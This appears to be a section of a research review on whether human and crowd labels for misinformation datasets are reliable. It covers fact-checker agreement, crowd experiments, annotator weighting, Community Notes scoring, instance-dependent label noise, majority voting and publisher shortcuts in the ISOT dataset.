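Timing explained most of the "unproven" cases. On 9 April 2021 Snopes could not establish whether the rapper DMX had been vaccinated against COVID-19 days before his heart attack; PolitiFact rated the claim false three days later. The one contradiction was over a sentence in which Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and PolitiFact thought it could include any American, so they disagreed on whether Carson had said this about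 illegal immigrants.

The figure of one contradiction in 749 probably overstates how well the two sites agree. Lee and colleagues used software to match claims by their wording, and people then reviewed only the pairs with different ratings. They found that 57 of those pairs were about different claims, so some of the 521 pairs counted as agreements probably were too. Most verdicts at both sites are also "false" or "mostly false", so the sites would often agree by chance. Markowitz and colleagues report nearly complete agreement on whether Trump's statements were true or false, but the *Post*'s database held only statements it had judged false or misleading. The 116 statements missing from the database may include some that the *Post* checked and found true, and the comparison could not detect those disagreements. The study's comparison with Snopes and FactCheck.org avoids this problem and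 found no conflicting verdicts, but in a sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, Snopes had covered only 8 and FactCheck.org only 21.

Agreement drops when fact-checkers can't choose what to judge. Allen and colleagues hired three experienced freelance fact-checkers and gave them 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Each fact-checker could spend up to 30 minutes on an article before calling it true, misleading, false or "can't tell". All three agreed on 49.3 per cent of the articles, only two agreed on 42.0 per cent, and all three differed on the remaining 8.7 per cent. Two of the fact-checkers picked at random would therefore agree on about 63 per cent of the articles (0.493 + 0.420/3).

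Fleiss' kappa, κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), corrects that figure for chance. P is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the fact-checkers assigned their answers at random in the same proportions. Allen and colleagues report a κ of 0.38, which implies a Pₑ of about 0.41. The fact-checkers' agreement was therefore a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. When they instead rated accuracy on a continuous scale, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 (0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones).

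These results are consistent with Lee and colleagues' if organisations mainly publish verdicts on claims they can settle, while Facebook's software also picked out articles that nobody could clearly judge true or false. Whole articles are also harder to sum up in one word than single claims. Expert labels are therefore quite dependable for plainly false claims, but for misleading articles they depend heavily on which expert assigned them.

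### What the crowd experiments found

Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, asked about 600 American workers on Mechanical Turk to judge how true 180 statements by politicians were. PolitiFact had checked 120 of the statements (20 for each of its grades), and RMIT ABC Fact Check had checked the other 60. Ten workers judged each statement on each of three scales, with 3, 6 and 101 levels, which gave 5,400 judgements. Workers had to support each answer with a web page they found through a search engine that left out the PolitiFact and ABC sites.

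Individual workers agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement between workers judging the same statement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was between 0.066 and 0.131 on every scale and for both sets of statements.

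Averages can still be informative when individuals agree this little. Write worker i's rating of statement j as

r_ij = t_j + b_j + e_ij

where t_j is the correct rating, b_j is an error that all workers share, and e_ij is the worker's own error. Averaging over k workers leaves t_j and b_j unchanged and divides the variance of the individual errors by k, provided that these are independent. If the ratings of two workers correlate at ρ, the averages of two separate groups of k workers correlate at kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), a result known as the Spearman–Brown formula. With ρ = 0.1, the correlation is 0.53 for groups of ten and 0.74 for groups of 26. Larger crowds therefore give more repeatable answers, shared errors included.

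In Roitero and colleagues' study, the crowd's average ratings rose roughly with the experts' grades. Workers could not tell "pants on fire" from "false", and ratings for neighbouring PolitiFact grades did not differ significantly on any scale. When the team merged the six grades into two, the average ratings for the true and false groups differed clearly (p < 0.01 on all three scales), but the crowd can still misjudge many individual statements despite this difference between groups. The workers may also have had some expert help, since the search engine did not hide FactCheck.org, which was among the sites they cited most.

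Combining ratings by taking their mean worked better than using the median or a majority vote. Majority votes tended to make statements look truer than the experts had rated them. For example, if four workers rate a statement 1 and six rate it 5, on a scale from 1 (false) to 7 (true), the most common rating is 5, on the true side. The mean is 3.4, on the false side, because it also reflects how low the other four ratings were.

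Crowds have done well on questions that experts consider settled. Bhuiyan and colleagues (2020) compared experts' credibility ratings of material on climate change with ratings from crowd workers and from journalism and media students. Allen and colleagues describe the lay ratings as highly correlated with the experts', but note that Bhuiyan's team deliberately chose scientific topics on which experts largely agree. A crowd's score on such topics is weak evidence of how well it would rate a disputed political story.

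For a more realistic test, Allen and colleagues used the 207 articles from Facebook. They recruited 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk and showed each the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles. Half of the participants also saw the publisher's web domain. Participants answered seven questions about each article's accuracy, and the researchers averaged the answers over politically balanced groups.

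When people could see the publisher, the average rating from eight of them correlated at 0.58 with the average from the three fact-checkers, which was not significantly below the correlation of 0.62 between individual fact-checkers. With 22 people the correlation was 0.66, significantly above it. With 26 people, the crowd's ratings separated true articles from the rest with a ROC-AUC of 0.86. The crowd did better on articles where the fact-checkers had been unanimous (0.90 to 0.92) than on those where they had disagreed (0.74 to 0.78).

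*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) tested crowds on fresh news and reached a less favourable conclusion. Professional fact-checkers and ordinary people judged 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. The stories came from left-leaning, right-leaning and unaligned outlets that earlier research had identified as producing false news. About 90 American adults read each story in full, for a total of 12,883 lay evaluations. The study treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as correct and used as its benchmark how often a single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the others. Two of the researchers explain the design in *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021).

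| Way of combining the lay ratings | Crowd | Single fact-checker |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, random or politically balanced crowd | Below 63% | 72.8% |
| Most common answer, people with high political knowledge | 64% | 72.8% |
| Best machine-learning models, with 25 ordinary people or 10 knowledgeable ones | 68% | 69.4% |

The machine-learning models learned to predict a verdict from the crowd's ratings. Most did no better than the simple rules that count votes. The two best came within 1.4 percentage points of the fact-checker benchmark for their set of articles, a gap too small to mean much, since the standard error of a score of 68 per cent on 135 articles is about 4 points. But choosing the best of several models after seeing the results makes them look more accurate than they are. These models also have to be trained on articles that experts have already labelled, so they reduce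 the need for experts but don't remove it.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Part of the difference lies in the benchmarks. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but took as their standard the correlation between one fact-checker and another. An average of three is a steadier target than any one of them, so it is easier to correlate with. Assume that all fact-checkers correlate with one another at 0.62. A fourth fact-checker of the same quality would then correlate with the average of the other three at

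0.62 / √[(1 + 2 × 0.62)/3] ≈ 0.72

which is higher than the crowd's 0.66. Converted the other way, 0.66 with the average corresponds to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, a little below the professionals' 0.62. Allen and colleagues also plotted the crowd against single fact-checkers in a supplement, but their headline claim rests on the more generous comparison. Similarly, they conclude that the crowd did particularly well on political news. In fact it agreed with the fact-checkers equally well on political and other articles, and looked better on politics because the fact-checkers agreed less with one another there.

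This can't account for the whole gap. Even on articles the fact-checkers disagreed on, Allen and colleagues' crowd matched their majority verdict of "true" or "not true" 74.2 per cent of the time, compared with less than 63 per cent for Godel and colleagues' simple rules. The comparison is rough, as the two sets of articles may contain different shares of true stories. How the answers were combined probably explains some of the rest. Allen and colleagues averaged seven graded answers from each person, while the simple rules counted each person's verdict as one vote. Roitero and colleagues had already found that voting discards useful information.

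Sanderson and Tucker point to the choice of articles. All the articles in their study came from unreliable outlets, whereas Facebook's set also included mainstream ones, and in their preliminary, unpublished research people judged mainstream news considerably more accurately. A mixed set also lets raters use the outlet as a clue, but this can't have been the main reason for the crowd's success, because showing the publisher raised Allen and colleagues' correlations by only 0.03 to 0.06. Allen and colleagues could not inspect how Facebook chose the articles and concede that it might have supplied easy ones. But their method did substantially better on headlines that researchers had picked for an earlier study, so Facebook's set was at least harder than the usual academic material.

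The studies also differed in timing. Many of the articles from Facebook were months or years old by the time the crowd saw them, so some raters could have already heard how the story turned out. Godel and colleagues' respondents often had to judge articles before any fact-checker had published. These respondents also read whole articles instead of headlines, which Sanderson and Tucker say changes people's judgements. The writer of a long fabricated article has more room to persuade readers, who also have more chances to notice something false. Neither team varied timing or the mix of outlets while keeping everything else the same, so the size of each effect is unknown.

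When labels are used to train classifiers, their timing may matter most. Allen and colleagues hope that crowd labels will help models adapt quickly, but people labelling stories on a new subject would have little published evidence to go on, like Godel and colleagues' respondents. Allen and colleagues' results apply more directly to labelling an archive, where there is less hurry and experts could do some of the work.

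### How screening raises agreement

Dataset makers often report agreement among their annotators as evidence of quality, but they usually remove some annotators first. *Misinfo Reaction Frames*, a dataset about readers' reactions to news headlines, reports 79 per cent pairwise agreement after removing workers whose accuracy fell below 70 per cent. That figure covers only the workers who passed, so it can't be compared directly with agreement in an unscreened crowd.

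Suppose half the workers in a pool label headlines as true or false with 90 per cent accuracy, the other half do so with 60 per cent accuracy, and their errors are independent. Two workers with accuracies a and b agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), so randomly chosen pairs agree about 63 per cent of the time on average. Removing the workers who are less than 70 per cent accurate raises this to 82 per cent, even though the headlines are no easier.

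This kind of screening can improve labels by removing careless workers. But it measures accuracy against answers that usually come from fact-checkers or the dataset's makers, and when those answers are wrong, a worker who correctly disagrees with them fails the test. If the test headlines are easy, passing also shows little about how well a worker can spot a convincing fake.

Roitero and colleagues used a weaker screen. Workers had to rate an obviously true statement above an obviously false one and spend at least two seconds on each item. Between 12 and 22 per cent of workers still failed, depending on the scale, and more than half gave up before finishing. Allen and colleagues decided against paying people for matching the fact-checkers, because this would have exposed the crowd to the same accusations of bias as the fact-checkers. They did test keeping only the raters who tended to agree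 more with fact-checkers, such as those with more political knowledge. With 26 raters per article the gain was not significant, but groups made up of these raters needed only about half as many people to match the agreement between fact-checkers. Their fact-checkers had also been selected, through a trial on 20 articles in which the team discussed substantial disagreements with them.

### Weighting annotators by their consistency

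Researchers can give more reliable annotators more influence instead of dropping the less reliable ones. EffiARA, a framework for annotating data, does this without known answers. It estimates each annotator's reliability from their agreement with other annotators and with their own earlier labels.

The researcher first distributes the items so that annotators share some of them, and later gives each annotator some of their own items again. Next, the researcher calculates the agreement between each pair of annotators and averages it for each person. Call this B. Agreement between a person's first and second labels for the same item is W. In simplified form, the person's reliability is

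R = λB + (1 − λ)W

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. Dividing by the average reliability gives weights with a mean of 1. During training, an error on an item counts in proportion to the weight of the person who labelled it.

In an invented example with three annotators, Ana and Ben agree with each other at 0.8, and each agrees with Cem at 0.4, so B is 0.6 for Ana and Ben and 0.4 for Cem. W, each annotator's agreement with themselves, is 0.9 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben and Cem. With λ = 0.5, the reliabilities of Ana, Ben and Cem are 0.75, 0.70 and 0.60, and their weights are about 1.10, 1.02 and 0.88. The classifier therefore learns a little less from Cem's labels.

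If Cem is careless, reducing his influence is an improvement. But he may disagree because he alone recognised several convincing hoaxes, in which case the method reduces the best annotator's influence. Self-agreement doesn't help here, because a person can believe the same hoax twice. It is more useful for detecting fatigue and drifting standards. Even professional editors who assign fact-check ratings may gradually shift their judgement (Poynter, 2017).

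### Community Notes and agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, the crowd fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), gives weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write notes adding context to posts they consider misleading, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. As *Trust the crowd* (2026) explains, a note appears on the post only when a diverse group of users rates it helpful.

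The core model in X's published documentation predicts the rating that user u will give note n, with 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful":

r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and i_u is the user's tendency to rate notes generously. The numbers f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The scale's meaning isn't set in advance. It is the dimension that best explains who likes which notes, and it often resembles left and right in politics. If f_u and f_n have the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint.

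The software chooses all these values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is heavier on i_n than on the viewpoint numbers, so the model explains high ratings by shared viewpoint where possible. In the basic version, a note counts as helpful once i_n reaches about 0.40.

Two invented notes each have 100 ratings, 80 from users with f_u = 1 and 20 from users with f_u = −1. All 80 users in the first group find note A helpful, and all 20 in the second find it unhelpful. In each group, 80 per cent find note B helpful. Both notes have an average rating of 0.8, so a simple vote can't separate them. If μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone and we ignore the penalties, fitting note A's ratings means solving 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0, which gives i_n = 0.2 and f_n = 0.5. For note B, i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0, and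 only note B passes the threshold.

This removes errors that people share because they are on the same side. An error common to both sides still raises i_n, just as a correct judgement would. An accurate note can also fail because one side dislikes what it says, so the absence of a visible note does not mean a post is true. Anyone using the system's output as training labels would have to treat most posts as unlabelled rather than true.

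Research on how readers respond to such notes is only indirect evidence of their accuracy. *Trust the crowd* reports that crowd fact-checks reduce confidence in misinformation as effectively as expert ones, but a persuasive note could do that even if it were wrong. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) reports that users rate notes as more helpful when they cite sources without a political slant. This ties the ratings more closely to evidence, although a note's writer can still misread a good source.

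Users of Community Notes also choose which posts to write about. *Trust the crowd* cites research in which crowd fact-checkers more often checked claims from people with opposing views. Allen and colleagues did not let their raters choose what to rate, and they do not claim that their results apply to users who can.

### What would settle whether crowds can stand in for experts

Comparing crowds with fact-checkers can't reveal mistakes that both groups make, so a decisive test would need stories later shown to be true or false by evidence that neither group had at the time, such as court records, revised statistics or a forger's confession. The sample should come from all the stories that circulated, not only those that fact-checkers chose to check.

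A study could separate the explanations that are confounded in the comparison between Allen and colleagues and Godel and colleagues. Crowds and fact-checkers would judge the same stories within three days of publication, and new groups of both would judge them again some months later. Some raters would see only the headline and others the full article. The researchers would have to choose the rule for combining ratings before seeing the results, and compare the crowd with both a single fact-checker and a panel.

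They would also need to report results separately for the stories that most lay people got wrong. A crowd could match the experts on 90 per cent of stories and fail on nearly all the well-made fabrications, and an overall score would not show this. If experts caught most of these fabrications, it would make sense to give them the stories that crowds find hard, provided that some signal other than the crowd's confidence could identify those stories. If experts missed these fabrications too, paying for expert labels would not solve the problem.

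## What a classifier learns when its annotators were deceived

An annotator may mislabel a story out of carelessness or because the story is convincing. Careless errors largely cancel out in a big dataset, but a classifier can learn the errors that convincing stories cause, as sceptics of human labels warn.

### Random errors and errors that depend on the item

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out that much of the machine-learning literature treats label errors as random. Decades of research in other fields suggest that the errors follow patterns, because some items are harder than others, some annotators are less reliable, and the same annotator does better on some days than on others.

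Instance-dependent label noise means labelling errors whose probability depends on the item. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) generalises the idea by giving each annotator j a separate function h_j(x), which sets the probability of each label for item x. In this model, deception means that most of these functions favour the wrong label for the same item.

A short calculation shows why the distinction matters. Let p be the probability that an item with a given text is false, and let ρ be the probability that an annotator gets such an item wrong, whether it is true or false. The probability q that the recorded label is "false" is then

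q = p(1 − ρ) + (1 − p)ρ

which rearranges to

q − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(p − ½)

If ρ is 0.3 for every item, the factor (1 − 2ρ) is 0.4. Because this is positive, an item is more likely to be labeled "false" than "true" exactly when it is more likely to be false than true. With enough data, a classifier trained on these labels therefore classifies items the same way as one trained on perfect labels. Its scores are less extreme (a p of 0.9 becomes a q of 0.66), and it needs more examples to learn them. But if ρ rises above 0.5 for one kind of item, the factor becomes negative and the classifier learns the opposite of the truth for that kind.

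*An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) used simulated labels to compare random errors with errors that depend on the item. With the same share of wrong labels, two-class tasks tended to be harder to learn when the errors depended on the item. Tasks with more classes showed the opposite, but misinformation datasets usually have two classes.

Simulations of this kind do not always resemble deception. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) describes one model that puts most errors on items near the boundary between two classes. That suits a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog, where annotators hesitate, but readers may believe a well-made hoax without hesitating.

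### When a majority vote makes labels worse

Dataset makers often ask several people to label each item and keep the majority's answer. Let 15 annotators judge a story independently, each with probability a of being right. The majority is right if at least eight of them are, which has the probability

P = Σ C(15, k) aᵏ(1 − a)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 8 to 15

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of 15. For a = 0.6, P is about 0.79. For a = 0.4, it is about 0.21. With 101 annotators the two figures become roughly 0.98 and 0.02. Voting helps with stories that most people judge correctly and does harm with stories that fool most people.

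Majority voting can lower accuracy even when annotators are right more than half the time on average. Suppose annotators are 90 per cent accurate on half of the stories and 30 per cent accurate on the rest, for an average of 60 per cent. A majority vote of 15 annotators gets nearly all of the first half right but only 5 per cent of the second half, so its overall accuracy is about 53 per cent, lower than the 60 per cent expected from a single annotator.

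In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation on language models, where they could control which voters were misled. Three copies of a model answered a question, and one or more of them also read a passage pointing to a wrong answer. When only one copy had read the passage, letting the copies debate was never significantly better than a majority vote, because the other two could outvote it. When two or three had read it, debate beat voting for two of the three models tested, by up to 24 percentage points. Human annotators might also correct one another by discussing a story, but they could talk each other into a mistake too.

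### Crude and polished falsehoods

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 false stories, 700 are crude and 300 are polished. Annotators label 90 per cent of the crude stories false, but only 30 per cent of the polished ones. A model that can distinguish the two kinds learns the usual label for each, so it classifies every crude story as false and every polished story as true. Its answers match the annotators' labels on 630 crude stories and 210 polished ones, or 84 per cent of the total, but it identifies only 70 per cent of the stories as false.

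Writers then improve until only 300 of every 1,000 false stories are crude and 700 are polished. The same model now agrees with 270 + 490 = 760 of the labels. Its agreement has dropped by only eight points, to 76 per cent, but the share of false stories it catches has dropped from 70 per cent to 30 per cent.

Recall calculated from the labels reveals more of the problem than agreement does, but still understates it. The annotators labelled 480 of the new stories false, and the model flags 270 of those, so its measured recall is 56 per cent. Majority voting hides most of this shortfall. If 15 independent annotators label each story, the majority labels almost every crude story false but only 5 per cent of the polished ones.

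| Labels in the test set | Mix of false stories | Agreement with labels | Recall measured from labels | Real recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator per story | 700 crude, 300 polished | 84% | 88% | 70% |
| One annotator per story | 300 crude, 700 polished | 76% | 56% | 30% |
| Majority of 15 | 700 crude, 300 polished | 98.5% | 98% | 70% |
| Majority of 15 | 300 crude, 700 polished | 96.5% | 90% | 30% |

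In the last row, a classifier that misses 70 per cent of the falsehoods appears to miss 10 per cent. The test understates the misses because the same people labelled the training and test data. This arrangement is common. He et al. note that automated detectors depend on human labels for validation as well as training.

Some teams choose test items by how well annotators agree. In *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024) tried EffiARA, their method of weighting annotators by consistency, on posts about the war in Ukraine. Six computer science students labelled posts as repeating a given false claim, debunking it or doing neither. The team tested only on items that two students had labelled the same way, each with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5, and treated the shared label as correct.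 Of the 2,096 items, 556 met these conditions.

If both students confidently made the same mistake, their wrong label would enter this test set as correct. The risk is lower than in most labelling projects, because fact-checkers had already debunked the claims and the students only had to match posts to those claims. But the selection also favours easy items. About 30 per cent of the items labelled "other" qualified for the test set, compared with 18 per cent of those labelled as misinformation.

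Whether a classifier repeats its annotators' mistakes depends on which features it uses and how common the polished stories are. The worked example assumes that the model separates polished stories from crude ones. Suppose instead that both kinds promote the same invented cure, and that the model relies only on the cure's name. It then has to classify all 1,000 stories the same way. In the original mix, annotators labeled 720 stories "false", so the model classifies every story as false and corrects all 280 mistakes. In the later mix, they labeled only 480 "false", so a model trained on those labels classifies every story as true and detects none of the misinformation.

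### How often falsehoods fool people

Searching online for evidence can make people more likely to believe misinformation. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on popular news articles, using the most common verdict of professional fact-checkers as the standard. In the first, 3,006 Americans each judged three articles within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online first. This encouragement raised the probability of rating a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, or 19 per cent, which implies a rise from about 30 per cent to about 36 per cent.

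In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6 per cent changed their answer to "true". Only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly believed it changed the other way. The third experiment repeated this with new people three to six months after the articles had appeared, giving fact-checkers time to respond. Searching still raised belief in the false articles by 6.6 points.

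The fifth experiment suggests a reason. A browser extension recorded the first ten results that Google returned to each participant. Of the people who searched for information about false articles, 38 per cent saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15 per cent for true articles. Searches that used a false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site 77 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned unreliable results 63 per cent of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did.

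Asking annotators to search the web may make their errors less independent, because annotators who copy the same headline into the same search engine see similar pages. Roitero and colleagues, for example, required crowd workers to support every judgement with a web page they had found.

Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth, so part of the effect on false articles may be a general increase in trust. That would make labels more accurate for true stories and less accurate for false ones. Some of the verdicts used as the standard were also uncertain. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies.

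*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite effect. In that study, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching online, and their average rating of the content fell by about a third of a standard deviation. The subject alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Aslett and colleagues' fourth experiment was also about COVID-19 and found that searching increased belief. People who search of their own accord, with better search terms or about more widely debunked claims, may well get better results.

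Whether a falsehood fools people also depends on how it is written. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, asked ten workers on Mechanical Turk to label news items "factual" or "nonfactual" from their own impressions. The workers caught 40.7 per cent of the false stories written by people, but only 24.2 per cent when ChatGPT had rewritten such stories in a "serious, calm and informative" style, under instructions to keep the content the same. Plain paraphrasing made little difference (38.4 per cent). The workers caught the fewest, 9.6 per cent, when ChatGPT had been asked simply to write a news item and had made up details such as names, dates and quotations.

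All the items in this test were false, so a worker who distrusted everything would have scored 100 per cent, and one who trusted most news would have scored badly whatever their skill. This affects the comparison between writing styles less, because the same ten people judged both. If they all saw the same rewritten stories, then with an average detection rate of 24.2 per cent, no more than about 40 per cent of the stories can have been caught by six or more workers (24.2/60). A majority vote would therefore have missed at least about 60 per cent. Chen and Shu conclude that it is difficult to obtain labels for training detectors of such text.

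Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also included true stories in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* They ran a competition at Penn State University in which 110 people used language models to write 252 fake news stories, with prizes for the most persuasive. The writers had to explain why each story was false, so the organisers did not rely on readers to determine whether it was true. Another 84 people, mostly students, each judged nine of the fakes and nine real articles without using the internet.

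Participants identified about 60 per cent of the fakes and did no better on the real articles. The organisers had told them to expect fakes, which probably made them more suspicious. The organisers had also deliberately picked unusual real stories, so ordinary news would probably have caused fewer false alarms. The result still shows that deceived annotators can mislabel both fake and real articles, since readers who have learned to expect polished fakes may reject strange but true reports.

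People found it hardest to catch stories that the writers had revised by hand, for instance to replace unnatural phrases and implausible names. A majority of three judges caught 38 per cent of them. This is weak evidence, because the percentages fit a group of only 13 stories, of which the judges caught five. GPT-4o, a language model, caught ten of the same group, which suggests that the texts still contained clues people had missed.

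Annotators also can't rely on spotting machine-written stories. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on news texts, including texts by six language models, and found no significant ability to tell machine-written texts from human-written ones. This finding is only about authorship, though, and a machine-written report can be accurate.

The rates of deception vary widely, and they are only roughly comparable because Aslett and colleagues let participants answer that they couldn't decide, while the other two experiments required a choice.

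| Study | False material | Share taken for true |
|---|---|---|
| Aslett and colleagues, first experiment | Popular articles, no encouragement to search | About 30% |
| Aslett and colleagues, first experiment | Popular articles, encouragement to search | About 36% |
| Wang and colleagues | Competition entries written with language models | About 40% |
| Chen and Shu | Stories by human writers | 59% |
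| Chen and Shu | Stories that ChatGPT had rewritten | 76% |
| Chen and Shu | News that ChatGPT had made up | 90% |

A majority vote would correct many of the errors in the first three rows if every story were equally deceptive. But an average of 30 per cent could also come from a set in which most stories fool hardly anyone and a few fool nearly everyone, and the majority would still label those few incorrectly.

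### Expert verdicts that did not last

Experts can also make the same labelling error, even when no hoax has fooled them. On 15 September 2020, Li-Meng Yan claimed on *Tucker Carlson Tonight* that the virus behind COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. PolitiFact rated the claim "Pants on Fire" in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory* (2020). On 17 May 2021, it withdrew the verdict from its database pending a review. An editor's note explained that the fact-check's sources had included researchers who asserted that the virus could not have been manipulated, and that this assertion was now more widely disputed.

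Nine days later, on 26 May 2021, Facebook announced that it would stop removing posts claiming the virus was man-made, "in light of ongoing investigations". The announcement appears in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a company post that Facebook kept extending. Facebook had announced the removals in February 2021. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made*, it did so after consulting health organisations, including the World Health Organization, that had "debunked" the claim.

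Neither organisation said that the claim was true. PolitiFact now described it as "unsupported by evidence and in dispute", and Facebook said only that it would stop removing the claim. The claim is narrower than the idea that the virus escaped from a laboratory, since a natural virus could have escaped from one.

Changing the label from "false" to "true" would therefore replace one unjustified label with another. The item should be removed or marked as unproven, but a two-class dataset has no label for unproven claims. Anyone who copied PolitiFact's verdicts before May 2021 may still have the old label, and a classifier trained on that copy has learned to treat such claims as false.

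PolitiFact relied on researchers, and Facebook relied on health organisations. If these sources shared the same scientific opinion, the agreement between the two verdicts was little extra evidence that either was right. RealClearInvestigations (2021) criticised PolitiFact's handling of the claim, objecting that the editor's note did not explain why PolitiFact had believed its sources over others. If fact-checkers published the evidence behind each verdict, dataset makers could see which labels depend on the same few sources. One prominent reversal is not enough to estimate how often this happens, and errors are easier to find when an organisation publishes its corrections.

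### What fact-checkers and small trusted sets can do

Defenders of human labels can fairly object that the experiments gave people poor conditions for judging news. Chen and Shu's workers went by their impressions, and Wang and colleagues' judges could not use the internet. Professional fact-checkers can consult specialists and original documents, and wait for better evidence. They may be able to expose a convincing hoax by calling the hospital it mentions.

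Professional skill helps less when fact-checkers have little time. The fact-checkers hired by Aslett and colleagues judged articles soon after publication, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.42, close to the 0.38 among Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers.

Experts can find out whether a dataset's labels are biased by checking a random sample. If the original mix of 700 crude and 300 polished falsehoods also included 1,000 true stories, and the annotators labelled all the true ones correctly, 1,280 stories would be labelled "true" and 280 of those (22 per cent) would be false. Experts who thoroughly checked a random 200 of the 1,280 would expect to find about 44 falsehoods, with a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly six percentage points. About 33 of the 44 would be polished, so the check would also show what kind of story had fooled the annotators. Testing the classifier on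 a separate set that experts had checked would show its real recall.

A small check works less well when falsehoods are rare. If only 1 per cent of the stories labelled true are false, a random sample of 200 would contain two false stories on average and would have a 13 per cent chance of containing none. Experts could focus on stories that resemble known polished fakes, but they would then probably overlook new kinds.

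Information about the annotators can also help to correct labels. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework* proposes a model that estimates the correct label from the rater's label and facts about the rater, and reports that it significantly improved classifiers on simulated data. Facts about real raters may help too. Loth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between people's self-reported expertise in a subject and the accuracy of their judgements, though this explains only about 12 per cent of the variation in accuracy. When a story fools experienced and inexperienced raters equally, the model cannot use their experience to correct the label.

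### What would settle the size of the effect

Aslett and colleagues, Chen and Shu, and Wang and colleagues measured what people believed, but none trained a classifier on those answers. Their results show that annotators can make systematic errors, but not how much those errors lower a classifier's recall.

A direct experiment would use stories whose truth is known independently of the annotators. Each story would have a crude and a polished version, so that polish did not predict truth. Lay people would label the stories, and researchers would train the same model on three sets of labels: the correct ones, the lay people's, and the correct ones with as many errors in each class as the lay people made, but placed at random. Researchers would then test all three models on new stories of known truth. The difference between the second and third models would measure the harm from which stories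 people got wrong, separately from how many they got wrong. Repeating the experiment with different proportions of polished stories, and with single labels as well as majority votes, would show when the harm becomes serious.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) controls the difficulty of each item by corrupting images to different degrees, which produces labeling errors that depend on the image. It finds that mild corruptions generally give error patterns closest to human disagreement. Researchers could similarly rewrite news stories to different degrees, then check that the resulting errors match those people make on real hoaxes.

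The experiment would also need an estimate of what share of falsehoods in circulation fool most annotators. To get one, experts could investigate a random sample of stories months after they appeared, including those that had looked ordinary. If 5 per cent of falsehoods fooled most annotators, a classifier that repeated all of those mistakes would lose five percentage points of recall. If the share were 70 per cent, as in the later mix of the worked example, it would lose 70.

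## Whether the classifiers detect falsehood or recognise publishers and topics

Even if every label is correct, a classifier may learn to recognise who wrote an article instead of whether it is true. This is a form of shortcut learning, in which a model scores well by relying on features that only happen to correlate with the labels in its dataset.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, a September 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Yuvraj Verma, divides each document into c, the content that bears on whether the document is true, and s, the traces that the publisher leaves in style, formatting and editing. When the two classes come from different publishers, s and the label y have high mutual information, so knowing s removes most of the uncertainty about y. A rule based on s then makes about as few errors in the dataset as a perfect rule based on c. Training favours whichever rule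 is easier to learn, and recognising house style is much easier to learn than checking facts. More articles from the same publishers don't help, because they contain the same ambiguity.

### Removing the obvious clues from ISOT

Verma tested this idea on ISOT, whose real articles all come from Reuters, and published the code. The first test gave a classifier only each article's subject tag. Real articles have one of two tags and fake articles have one of six others, so the classifier reached an F1 of 1.000. A high score from any study that included the tag as an input therefore doesn't show that its classifier learned anything from the text.

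ISOT had two more leaks. The agency's name appears in 99.2 per cent of the real articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones. The dataset also contains thousands of duplicates, nearly all of them fake. With an ordinary random split, 19.4 per cent of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data, where a model could have memorised them.

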